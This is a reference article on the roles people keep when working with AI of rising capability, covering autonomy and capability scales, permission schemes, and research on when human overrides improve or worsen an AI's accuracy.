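# The roles people keep when they work with AI, from average to superhuman ability

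## How capable the AI is, and how much it does alone

In human-AI collaboration, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems work on the same task. For example, a translator might correct a machine's draft, or an office worker might hand a whole assignment to an AI agent, a program that can browse the web, run code or send messages as well as write. In each case somebody has settled, deliberately or not, which parts of the work a person keeps.

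The roles people can workably keep change as AI goes from average human ability at a task to better than any human. They depend on both the system's capability and its autonomy. Capability is how well the AI performs a task compared with skilled people. Autonomy is how far its designers mean it to act without a person's involvement. A developer can build a very capable system that does nothing without permission, but people easily confuse the two properties because they tend to rise together.

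Decades before chatbots, engineers were grading how work is split between people and computers. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how the operator's role in controlling remote underwater vehicles changes with the degree of automation. An operator might share control, working at the same time as the computer, or trade it, handing over the whole job for a while. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales to the ten levels of automation in that report. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the ten levels into a model of types and levels of automation. The engineering body SAE then drew up the levels of driving automation that regulators and car makers use, and scales for AI in general followed.

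### Levels of performance and levels of autonomy

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed levels for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A competent system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system reaches the 90th, and an exceptional system (originally "virtuoso") reaches the 99th. A superhuman system outperforms everyone.

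The AI is compared with adults who have the skill in question, so the lower levels are harder to reach than they sound. An AI that writes Finnish as well as the median fluent writer of Finnish counts only as competent, even though it writes Finnish better than nearly everyone on Earth.

Morris and colleagues also separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones. Among narrow systems, they rate the chess computer Deep Blue as exceptional and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, as superhuman.

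Their second scale describes how a person and an AI interact. For each of its six levels, they suggest what capability would probably make it workable and what new risks it brings.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that probably makes it workable | Example risks it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | None | None beyond those of today |
| 1. AI as a tool | The person controls the task and automates dull sub-tasks | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill; disruption of established industries |
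| 2. AI as a consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3. AI as a collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI | Treating the AI as human; rapid social change |
| 4. AI as an expert | The AI drives the work; the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Society-wide ennui; mass job loss; decline of human exceptionalism |
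| 5. AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misaligned goals; concentration of power |

The third and fourth columns are informed guesses, and Morris and colleagues offer no data on how often any of these harms occurs. The risks also accumulate, since loss of skill begins at the first level and nothing about the later levels removes it. But some risks shrink as systems become more capable. Morris and colleagues expect an expert general system to make fewer plain mistakes in carrying out tasks than an emerging or competent one, although it threatens more jobs.

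### One request, five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. The paper illustrates this with an example in which only the user's role changes, while the agent's model, tools and request stay the same. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

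As an operator, the user does the planning while the agent stays in the background. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions when the user starts charting a dataset. It carries out only what the user has asked for or accepted.

A user acting as a collaborator edits the agent's draft plan directly. The user assigns reading and summarising to the agent and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. They work in parallel and can pool their findings in a shared document. When the agent reaches a paywall, it reports the problem, and the user decides to skip the article. If the agent starts looping or inventing references, the user can take over its work immediately.

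A user acting as a consultant may not have that power. The agent plans and executes, and the user comments, pauses it or asks for changes. In this example, the user does not want any quantitative analysis in the plan before seeing the research questions, so the agent drops that step. It later asks the user which strands of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable.

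The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for something consequential. When writing a report, for example, it shows its plan but does not wait for comments. It chooses the datasets itself, skips articles it cannot open, and asks for an access key if an analysis tool requires one. At the end, it asks the approver to confirm the format it has chosen, a casual document in bullet points. It would have asked a person in the consultant role a more open question, about what the report most needs to do.

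A user who acts as an observer receives a finished report. The agent finds the data, writes the analysis code, polishes the text and revises its own plan along the way. The user can read an activity log and shut the agent down in an emergency, but cannot otherwise steer it.

The same agent could consult its user at every turn or never. Feng and colleagues do not rank the five roles. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes expert work and for people who are learning a skill, and the approver role for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. Their main worry about approvers is that people who have disengaged may approve things they would have refused had they looked. They also acknowledge that a user's involvement can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow, and experiments on joint judgement support this in some settings.

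The two scales use "consultant" in different ways, which can confuse anyone who reads both. At level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which helps when called on, while at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, it is the user, whom a largely independent agent consults.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also comes close to measuring capability. It runs an agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent passes some threshold of success, and assigns a level based on how much help the agent needed. A strong agent whose developer built it to ask permission constantly might not need any of that permission to do the task well.

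### Capability sets a ceiling

Morris and colleagues say that higher capability makes more autonomy possible but does not determine how much an AI has. For example, they say, even when fully self-driving cars are everywhere, people will have reasons to use a car with no automation, such as teaching a learner, holding a driving test, enjoying the drive, or getting through weather in which the sensors fail.

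Companies have begun to build this distinction into their procedures. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that rates every agent on what it can do and on what it may do. The capability rating sets the highest permission level that reviewers can consider. Reviewers then weigh the possible impact, whether anyone could undo the agent's actions, and who would be accountable, and choose a level whose risk they accept. If even the lowest level is too risky, the application goes back for redesign. Two equally capable agents could therefore get very different permissions if one commits changes to a software repository, which engineers can roll back, and the other sends commands to an industrial chemical process, whose effects they can't roll back. Zheng and colleagues call the human roles at the five permission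 levels "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off", and they expect most real applications to stay within the first three.

People do not have to give a more capable AI more autonomy, but its capability creates pressure to do so. An agent that takes hundreds of steps is not much use to a person who must approve each one, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats step-by-step approval as impossible once chains of action grow long and complex. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

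At least among programmers, people have let AI do less on its own than it could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with agents running on the company's Claude models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its coding agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily and did not jump when new models came out, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

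The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though part of the rise may follow automatically, because someone who vets every action beforehand has little left to interrupt. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

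### Who is leading the decision

The scales so far describe a product's settings. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, instead takes a particular decision inside an organisation and looks at who frames the problem, generates and challenges the options, redirects the work, decides, and answers for the result. The possibilities range from human-dominant to AI-dominant.

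"Pure Human" work is at one end, where people keep AI out because its presence would make the outcome worse, as when a senior clinician talks through irreversible options with a cancer patient. In a "Centaur", the human leads and the AI contributes, for instance by producing scenarios that a chief executive uses to choose a direction. In "Co-equal" work, each side must be able to change the course of the work, including what counts as evidence. In a "Minotaur", the AI leads while people oversee it and handle exceptions. Jadad's example is a hospital triage system that sets the default order of patients, which clinicians have a limited ability to override. "Pure AI" covers cases such as high-frequency trading, where humans react too slowly to help.

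An outsider could identify the middle positions on this spectrum, such as Centaur and Minotaur, by watching who does what. The two ends, Pure Human and Pure AI, are harder to identify because Jadad's definitions require that adding the other party would do damage, and most organisations will not have evidence of that. The spectrum is also a conceptual proposal not based on experiments, and Jadad accepts that performance may not differ consistently between positions.

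Its most useful part is the account of drift. A team can move from Centaur towards Minotaur as the system improves and people challenge it less, while the committees, sign-off sheets and settings stay the same. An agent's official autonomy level may therefore be a poor guide to who is making the decisions.

### Tools and teammates

Much of the research on these pairings calls them "human-AI teams", and how "team" is defined affects which studies can be compared. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a US study of military teams, follows psychology in defining a team as two or more members with a common goal, assigned roles and interdependence. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither is a teammate. An AI system qualifies only if it and the person depend on each other's work and it has some freedom in how it does its part.

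The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues against describing AI systems as teammates. He thinks the word raises expectations that designers cannot meet, and that names like "supertools" make it clearer that the system serves its user's goals. The committee keeps the teammate metaphor because it draws attention to coordination and mutual back-up, which matter more as systems become more capable. But the committee rejects any suggestion that teammates are equal in authority or responsibility, and reports general agreement in the field that a human should be in charge.

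Researchers use the word "team" loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams, containing 54 studies, and found five main types of team based on features such as who leads and whether the members could swap roles.

In the largest category, with 18 studies, an AI assistant made a recommendation before a person decided, often about what an image showed. Another 11 studies had teams of three or more members in distinct roles, such as an AI navigator flying reconnaissance with a human pilot and a human photographer. In 6, one person and one AI had to go back and forth because neither could finish alone, as in a cooking game where each controlled different steps. In 4, a person and an AI did the same job side by side, typically in a video game, and in 3, a larger group did so. The remaining 12 studies fit none of these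 five categories.

Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding about one type may well not apply to another. A lesson about shared leadership from two players passing a ball in *Rocket League* is of little use to a person who accepts or rejects an AI's label for a photograph. They also calculate that 25 of the 54 studies don't qualify as teams if a team requires an AI that has unique abilities and is more than a tool. Their sample covers only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and one of the two did the coding, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the range of types.

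### Four arrangements and eight functions

The rest of this reference is organised around its own grouping, which combines ideas from the scales above. None of their authors uses this grouping.

| Arrangement | How the work divides | Nearest equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led work | The person plans and decides, and the AI supplies parts of the work on request | Feng and colleagues' operator; Jadad's Centaur |
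| Shared work | A person and an AI of comparable ability each do the parts they do better | Feng and colleagues' collaborator; Jadad's Co-equal |
| Supervised AI work | The AI plans and carries out the task, while a person specifies it, approves key steps and handles exceptions | Feng and colleagues' consultant and approver; Jadad's Minotaur |
| Human authority over superhuman AI | The AI outperforms every person at the task, while people choose its purposes, authorise its use and answer for the result | Morris and colleagues' superhuman level, at any degree of autonomy |

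In the fourth arrangement, shown in the last row, no person can do the task better than the AI, which changes how useful a person's check on the answer can be. The AI is not necessarily more autonomous than in the earlier rows. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman at its task but predicts nothing until somebody submits a sequence.

In any arrangement, people may keep up to eight functions: setting goals, supplying information, doing part of the work, choosing, checking, stopping, explaining and answering for the outcome. In the request for a report on the economy, setting the goal means deciding that the report is worth having and what it is for. The user might supply information by giving the agent a password or telling it that the readers are legislators, and might do part of the work by running the data analysis. Choosing is picking one research question over another, and checking is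 opening the references to see whether they exist and support the text. Stopping can mean switching the agent off or abandoning the project. Explaining means telling readers the reasons for the report's conclusions, and answering for the outcome means taking the consequences if the report misleads them.

A person can easily have some of these functions without the others. Feng and colleagues' observer did none of the work and had no say in how it was done, but could stop it, and may still have to answer to an employer for the report. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone must answer for work without the knowledge or control that blame normally requires.

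### The level belongs to the task

None of these labels applies to an AI system as a whole. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of September 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding, but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Models have improved greatly since then, but they are still much better at some things than at others, which a single overall rating hides. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object even to dividing systems into narrow and general. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are.

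An AI's performance also depends on how people use it. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work.

One job can therefore contain several arrangements. An agent writing the report on the economy may summarise papers faster and more accurately than its user, match the user at analysing data, and have a poor sense of what the readers already know. It would then make sense for the agent to write the summaries under supervision, for both to share the analysis, and for the user to decide the framing. The division would also depend on the user, since an undergraduate might do best to leave the analysis to the same agent, while a labour economist might want to redo it.

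## When a person's judgement adds accuracy to an AI's

A labour economist who redoes an agent's analysis will catch some of its mistakes but also replace some correct figures with wrong ones. The report ends up more accurate than the agent's draft only if the corrections outnumber the new errors.

Researchers compare the performance of a person working with AI against two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the person with AI does better than both baselines. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a poor forecaster can do it by copying a good AI, without contributing anything.

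### The break-even ratio

Suppose an AI gets a share *a* of its answers right, and a person then settles the final answers. The person corrects a share *c* of the AI's errors and overturns a share *s* of its right answers. The team's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Here *a*(1 − *s*) counts the right answers that survive the person's review, and (1 − *a*)*c* counts the errors that the person puts right. The team beats the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *as*, or

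*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. As the AI improves, the person has more chances to make a correct answer wrong for each chance to fix a wrong one.

A person might correct 40% of an AI's errors and overturn 5% of its right answers, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 answers this person fixes 40 of the 100 errors but spoils 45 of the 900 right answers, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5%. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the same person fixes only 4 of the 10 errors and spoils about 50 of the 990 right answers.

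| AI alone | Ratio needed to break even | Person with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78.5% | +8.5 points |
| 80% | 4 | 84% | +4 points |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% | −0.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | 92.3% | −2.8 points |
| 99% | 99 | 94.5% | −4.6 points |

To meet this condition on yes-or-no questions, the person must be right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with the AI. The person in the example is right in 47% of those cases with the 90%-accurate AI and about 7% with the 99%-accurate AI.

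Catching more errors can't always make up for overturning right answers. Someone who catches every error but overturns 5% of right answers makes the result worse once the AI is more than about 95% accurate. If the AI is 99% accurate and a person catches 40% of its errors, they improve the result only if they overturn fewer than about one in 250 of its right answers.

The example holds the two rates fixed while the AI improves, but in practice they may change. People might overturn fewer answers once they learn how good the AI is. The remaining errors might also be harder to spot, which would lower *c*.

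### Eight patterns of reliance

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) break the same sum into smaller parts. In their set-up, a person answers, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Each of these three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight "reliance patterns". The last column below gives the counts from one of their case studies, in which 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose colorectal lesions in 504 video clips.

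| First answer | AI | Final answer | Pattern | Bias that may encourage it | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | Self-anchoring | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation | 827 |
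| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithmic aversion | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias | 6,464 |

Algorithmic aversion is distrust of a machine's advice, and self-anchoring is reluctance to leave one's first answer. The same distrust can lead to a good or bad outcome, depending on whether the AI was wrong.

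Campagner and colleagues derive two conditions from these patterns. Human Correction holds when people who keep their own answer against the AI's are right more often than wrong. The endoscopists who kept theirs were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Algorithmic Correction holds when switching to the AI's answer corrects more mistakes than it introduces. The endoscopists' switches corrected 827 mistakes and introduced 540.

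If people never reject an answer that they and the AI share, synergy occurs exactly when Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold. Human Correction, which is the break-even condition written in counts, makes the team more accurate than the AI, and Algorithmic Correction makes it more accurate than the unaided person. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs checking, because a team that is more accurate than the AI is then also more accurate than the person.

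The endoscopists did sometimes reject a shared answer, and more often than not they were right to. They corrected 42% of the AI's errors and overturned 5.5% of its right answers, almost the same rates as in the worked example. But this AI was right only 73% of the time, so the first rate had to be only 2.7 times the second for them to improve on its accuracy, and it was 7.6 times. With the AI, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% unaided.

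### The dominance trap

The endoscopists' study is one of seven clinical case studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. In all seven, the doctors answered before seeing the AI's answer. The rates in this table are calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | *c* | *s* | *c*/*s* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
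| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

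Synergy appeared in the three studies where the doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it, so they miss the rare cases in which they know better. The researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's trips to the cinema but doesn't account for the fact that he has just broken his leg.

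The counts support only part of that explanation. Human Correction did fail in all four studies, but the doctors had hardly become submissive. Most of the damage came from good advice that they ignored. Across the studies, they kept a wrong first answer 1,339 times when the AI was right, and gave up a right first answer only 169 times when the AI was wrong.

The trap is partly arithmetic, because a more accurate AI raises the ratio that doctors need. The seven studies differed in specialty and participants, and five used a simulated AI, so they can't isolate the effect of the AI's accuracy on how people behave.

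### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is accepting an AI's wrong answer when one's own judgement was, or would have been, right. It lowers *c*. In many workplaces the AI answers first and nobody records what the person would have said without it, so researchers have to compare people who saw the AI's answer with people who did not.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* traces the term "automation bias" to a 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka. In early studies, faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in a flight simulation and radiologists to miss cancers. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

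The bias varies a good deal in frequency between settings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found it in about 7% of cases among pathologists. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it may have made the resulting errors worse. These pathologists were more inclined to reject advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was right.

An average can also hide situations in which people are much easier to mislead. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, read an AI's answer with its cited sources, and then revise if they wished. When the physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These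 numbers are small. The study also didn't randomly assign the persuasive citations, so the questions that had them may have been more confusing.

The AI raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, which is clear augmentation. But the study's counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so there was no synergy. Here too, the physicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 61 cases they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, and in 17 they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

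Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same imbalance in ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from detecting skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases. These figures imply that people corrected about 45% of its errors but replaced about 18% of its right answers with wrong ones. The first rate is 2.5 times the second, but it had to be more than 3.3 times as high for people to improve on the AI's accuracy.

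The loss in accuracy can be large when the AI is good. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who received advice from a lie-detection model with 90% accuracy reached only 76%. They must have rejected over 15% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Meta-analyses of such experiments also find that, on average, a person and an AI together do no better than the better of the two alone.

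In-Mind gives some reasons why people override an AI that is usually right. The person who is legally responsible feels a need to contribute, and simply approving the AI's answer feels wrong even when it would give the best results. People also underestimate how accurate these systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and are more willing to dismiss advice if they think it comes from a machine.

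### Telling good advice from bad

Telling people to trust the AI more would fix only part of this. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's willingness to take advice from their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who becomes more willing to take advice will overturn fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors, so *c* and *s* both fall. People who are bad at telling right advice from wrong can improve the ratio mainly by saving their overrides for the clearest errors.

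Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie if they disagree. Nobody has to judge advice. This was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. On these pooled figures, the procedure roughly matches the AI's own accuracy, so it mostly recovers the accuracy people lose when they take advice badly. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

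Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove, in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, that following whichever of a person and an AI is more confident can be less accurate than relying on either alone. They assume that both give calibrated probabilities, so that the answer is yes in 70% of the cases where one of them says 70%. The same result holds for any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

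This happens because calibration is measured across all of a forecaster's cases. When a doctor is 95% sure, she may be right 95% of the time overall, but far less often when the AI disagrees. The exception is complete certainty, since a calibrated party who is completely certain is always right. One party can therefore safely make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious errors. Otherwise, a guarantee requires independent judgements or records of how the two parties have done in the same cases. The theorem does not show that combining judgements usually fails, and a hospital with good records could do much better.

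Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much accuracy people could add to an AI's answers. They gave people recruited online and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same questions, which ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the people were right on another 8.9% that the AI got wrong. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have added those 8.9 percentage points. Choosing by confidence added only 0.4 points, because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. Experts might have caught more of the AI's errors than these participants did.

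### Information that overlaps

People can correct an AI most usefully when they know something it doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this idea. In the model, an AI's help changes a person's performance by the value of the information it adds to what they already know, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger than that value, the person does worse with the AI's help, even though its advice contains useful information.

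The value of an AI's information depends on who receives it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they work from separate evidence, flags from both raise the chance to 83%. If they both read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag adds almost nothing.

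In Amin and colleagues' model, the world contains many small cues about the right answer, and the person and the AI each see some of them. They define information overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If AI improves while drawing on the same kinds of source, the overlap stays roughly constant, because the person already has about the same share of the cues that new systems add. A new sensor or data source could change the overlap.

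Correlation neglect means treating the AI's answer as independent confirmation of a person's judgement when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor who notices a shadow on a scan and then sees that the AI flagged the patient because of it may count the shadow twice.

To measure the cost, the model gives each source of information a precision, which is higher when its errors are smaller. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's, τ_A for the AI's, *T* for their total and λ for the overlap. A person who neglects the overlap has an average squared error of

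1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The 1/*T* is the error they would have if all the sources really were independent, and the rest is the cost of the overlap.

### What happens as the AI improves

The best arrangement depends on the overlap and on how precise the AI is. This table assumes that the person's own information is exactly as precise as what everyone knows beforehand.

| Overlap | Example | Best arrangement as the AI improves |
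|---|---|---|
| Low (under 50%) | 45% | Person with AI until the AI is about 1.55 times as precise as the person, then AI alone |
| Intermediate (50% to 75%) | 67% | Person alone until the AI is 0.68 times as precise, person with AI until it is 1.10 times as precise, then AI alone |
| High (over 75%) | 85% | Person alone until the AI is as precise as the person, then AI alone |

When overlap is low, the AI contributes more new information than old, so even a weak one helps. When overlap is intermediate, a weak AI mostly repeats what the person knows, and the double counting does more harm than the new information does good. A stronger AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting, but an AI only somewhat stronger than that does better alone. When overlap is high, combining the person and the AI is never the best option. The 75% boundary would be higher if the person's own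 information were more precise.

In all three cases, AI-only decisions eventually become more accurate than decisions that include the person because, as the AI improves, the benefit of the person's information shrinks faster than the error added by double counting. If the AI becomes ten times as precise, the person's information reduces the error by roughly a hundredth as much as before, while double counting at a given overlap still adds about a tenth as much. The break-even formula gives the same result, since a person who overturns right answers at any fixed rate will eventually add more errors than they could correct.

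Both results depend on people not getting better at using AI. An ideal user would work out which part of the AI's answer was new and use only that, and would never do worse than the AI alone. If the person's and the AI's information did not overlap, correlation neglect would not reduce accuracy. Training people, or designing displays that separate new evidence from familiar, could therefore keep the combination useful for longer. The exact thresholds apply only to correlation neglect. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues studied, people's main mistake was to ignore good advice, which would produce different thresholds.

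Even a person who reasons perfectly can't always be sure of gaining from an AI's prediction if they don't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine when they can. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person only needs to know that the AI's predictions have some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only with a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. On forecasting and social science questions, the errors of people and language models tended to go in the same direction. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced this correlation but did not consistently remove it.

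### What the models assume

These models assume that the person and the AI have the same goal. A doctor paid for each procedure, or an AI designed to sell a product, may favour wrong answers that lead to more procedures or sales. How often people catch honest mistakes may be a poor guide to how often they catch these.

The models also need a right answer that somebody can check. As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, researchers can calculate synergy only afterwards, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to override the AI today. The rates from last year's cases may no longer hold after an update to the AI. Some of the economist's decisions, such as how to frame the report, may never have an agreed answer to check against.

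The baseline also matters. A person and an AI who both perform poorly can achieve synergy and still be bad at the job, and nobody can achieve synergy with a perfect AI, even though simply following it would be very reliable. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, the better of the two answers in each case. A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can never beat it. In the colorectal study, for instance, either the endoscopist or the AI was right in 87% of decisions, but together they reached only 80%.

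The models measure only accuracy, so they leave out the time that checking takes, errors that fall mainly on one group of patients, and reasons for keeping human authority other than accuracy. They also treat all errors as equally bad, though this is easy to change. If each error a person catches matters *w* times as much as each one they introduce, the break-even ratio falls to *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *w*. The person in the worked example would then be worth adding to the 99% AI if *w* were above about 12, which is plausible if they catch missed cancers and the errors they introduce are unnecessary follow-up scans.

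## Experiments on people and AI judging together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. On average, the combination did better than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did better alone (synergy).

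### Who was better to begin with

The experiments covered tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices, so the meta-analysis needed a common unit. Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score together − average baseline score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants, and *J* is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. For augmentation, the baseline is people alone. For synergy, it is people alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in that experiment. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means people with AI scored about 2.3 points below the baseline.

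The average for synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. For augmentation it was +0.64, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher than about 74% of people without it.

The average for synergy combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = +0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

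In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants from the same pool used the same kind of interface for several tasks. One task was to choose which of ten species a photographed bird belonged to, and another was to decide whether a hotel review was fake. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
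| Bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the break-even ratio was 2.7 to 1 for each. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the reviews, people working alone did little better than guessing, and those working with the AI would have scored four percentage points higher if they had accepted all its answers.

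Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This explanation fits these results, but the tasks also differ in other ways. If the AI names the wrong species, a person can check the name against the photograph, but a hotel review may contain nothing that helps them check the AI's answer.

The synergy effect also varied with the kind of work. It was −0.27 when people chose between set options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The second figure comes from only 34 of the 370 measurements and the true effect could be zero, although the difference between the two figures is statistically significant. Creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, which may explain the difference.

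In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the meta-analysis is mostly evidence about people taking advice from AI.

### The same question with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The same researchers have now repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear.

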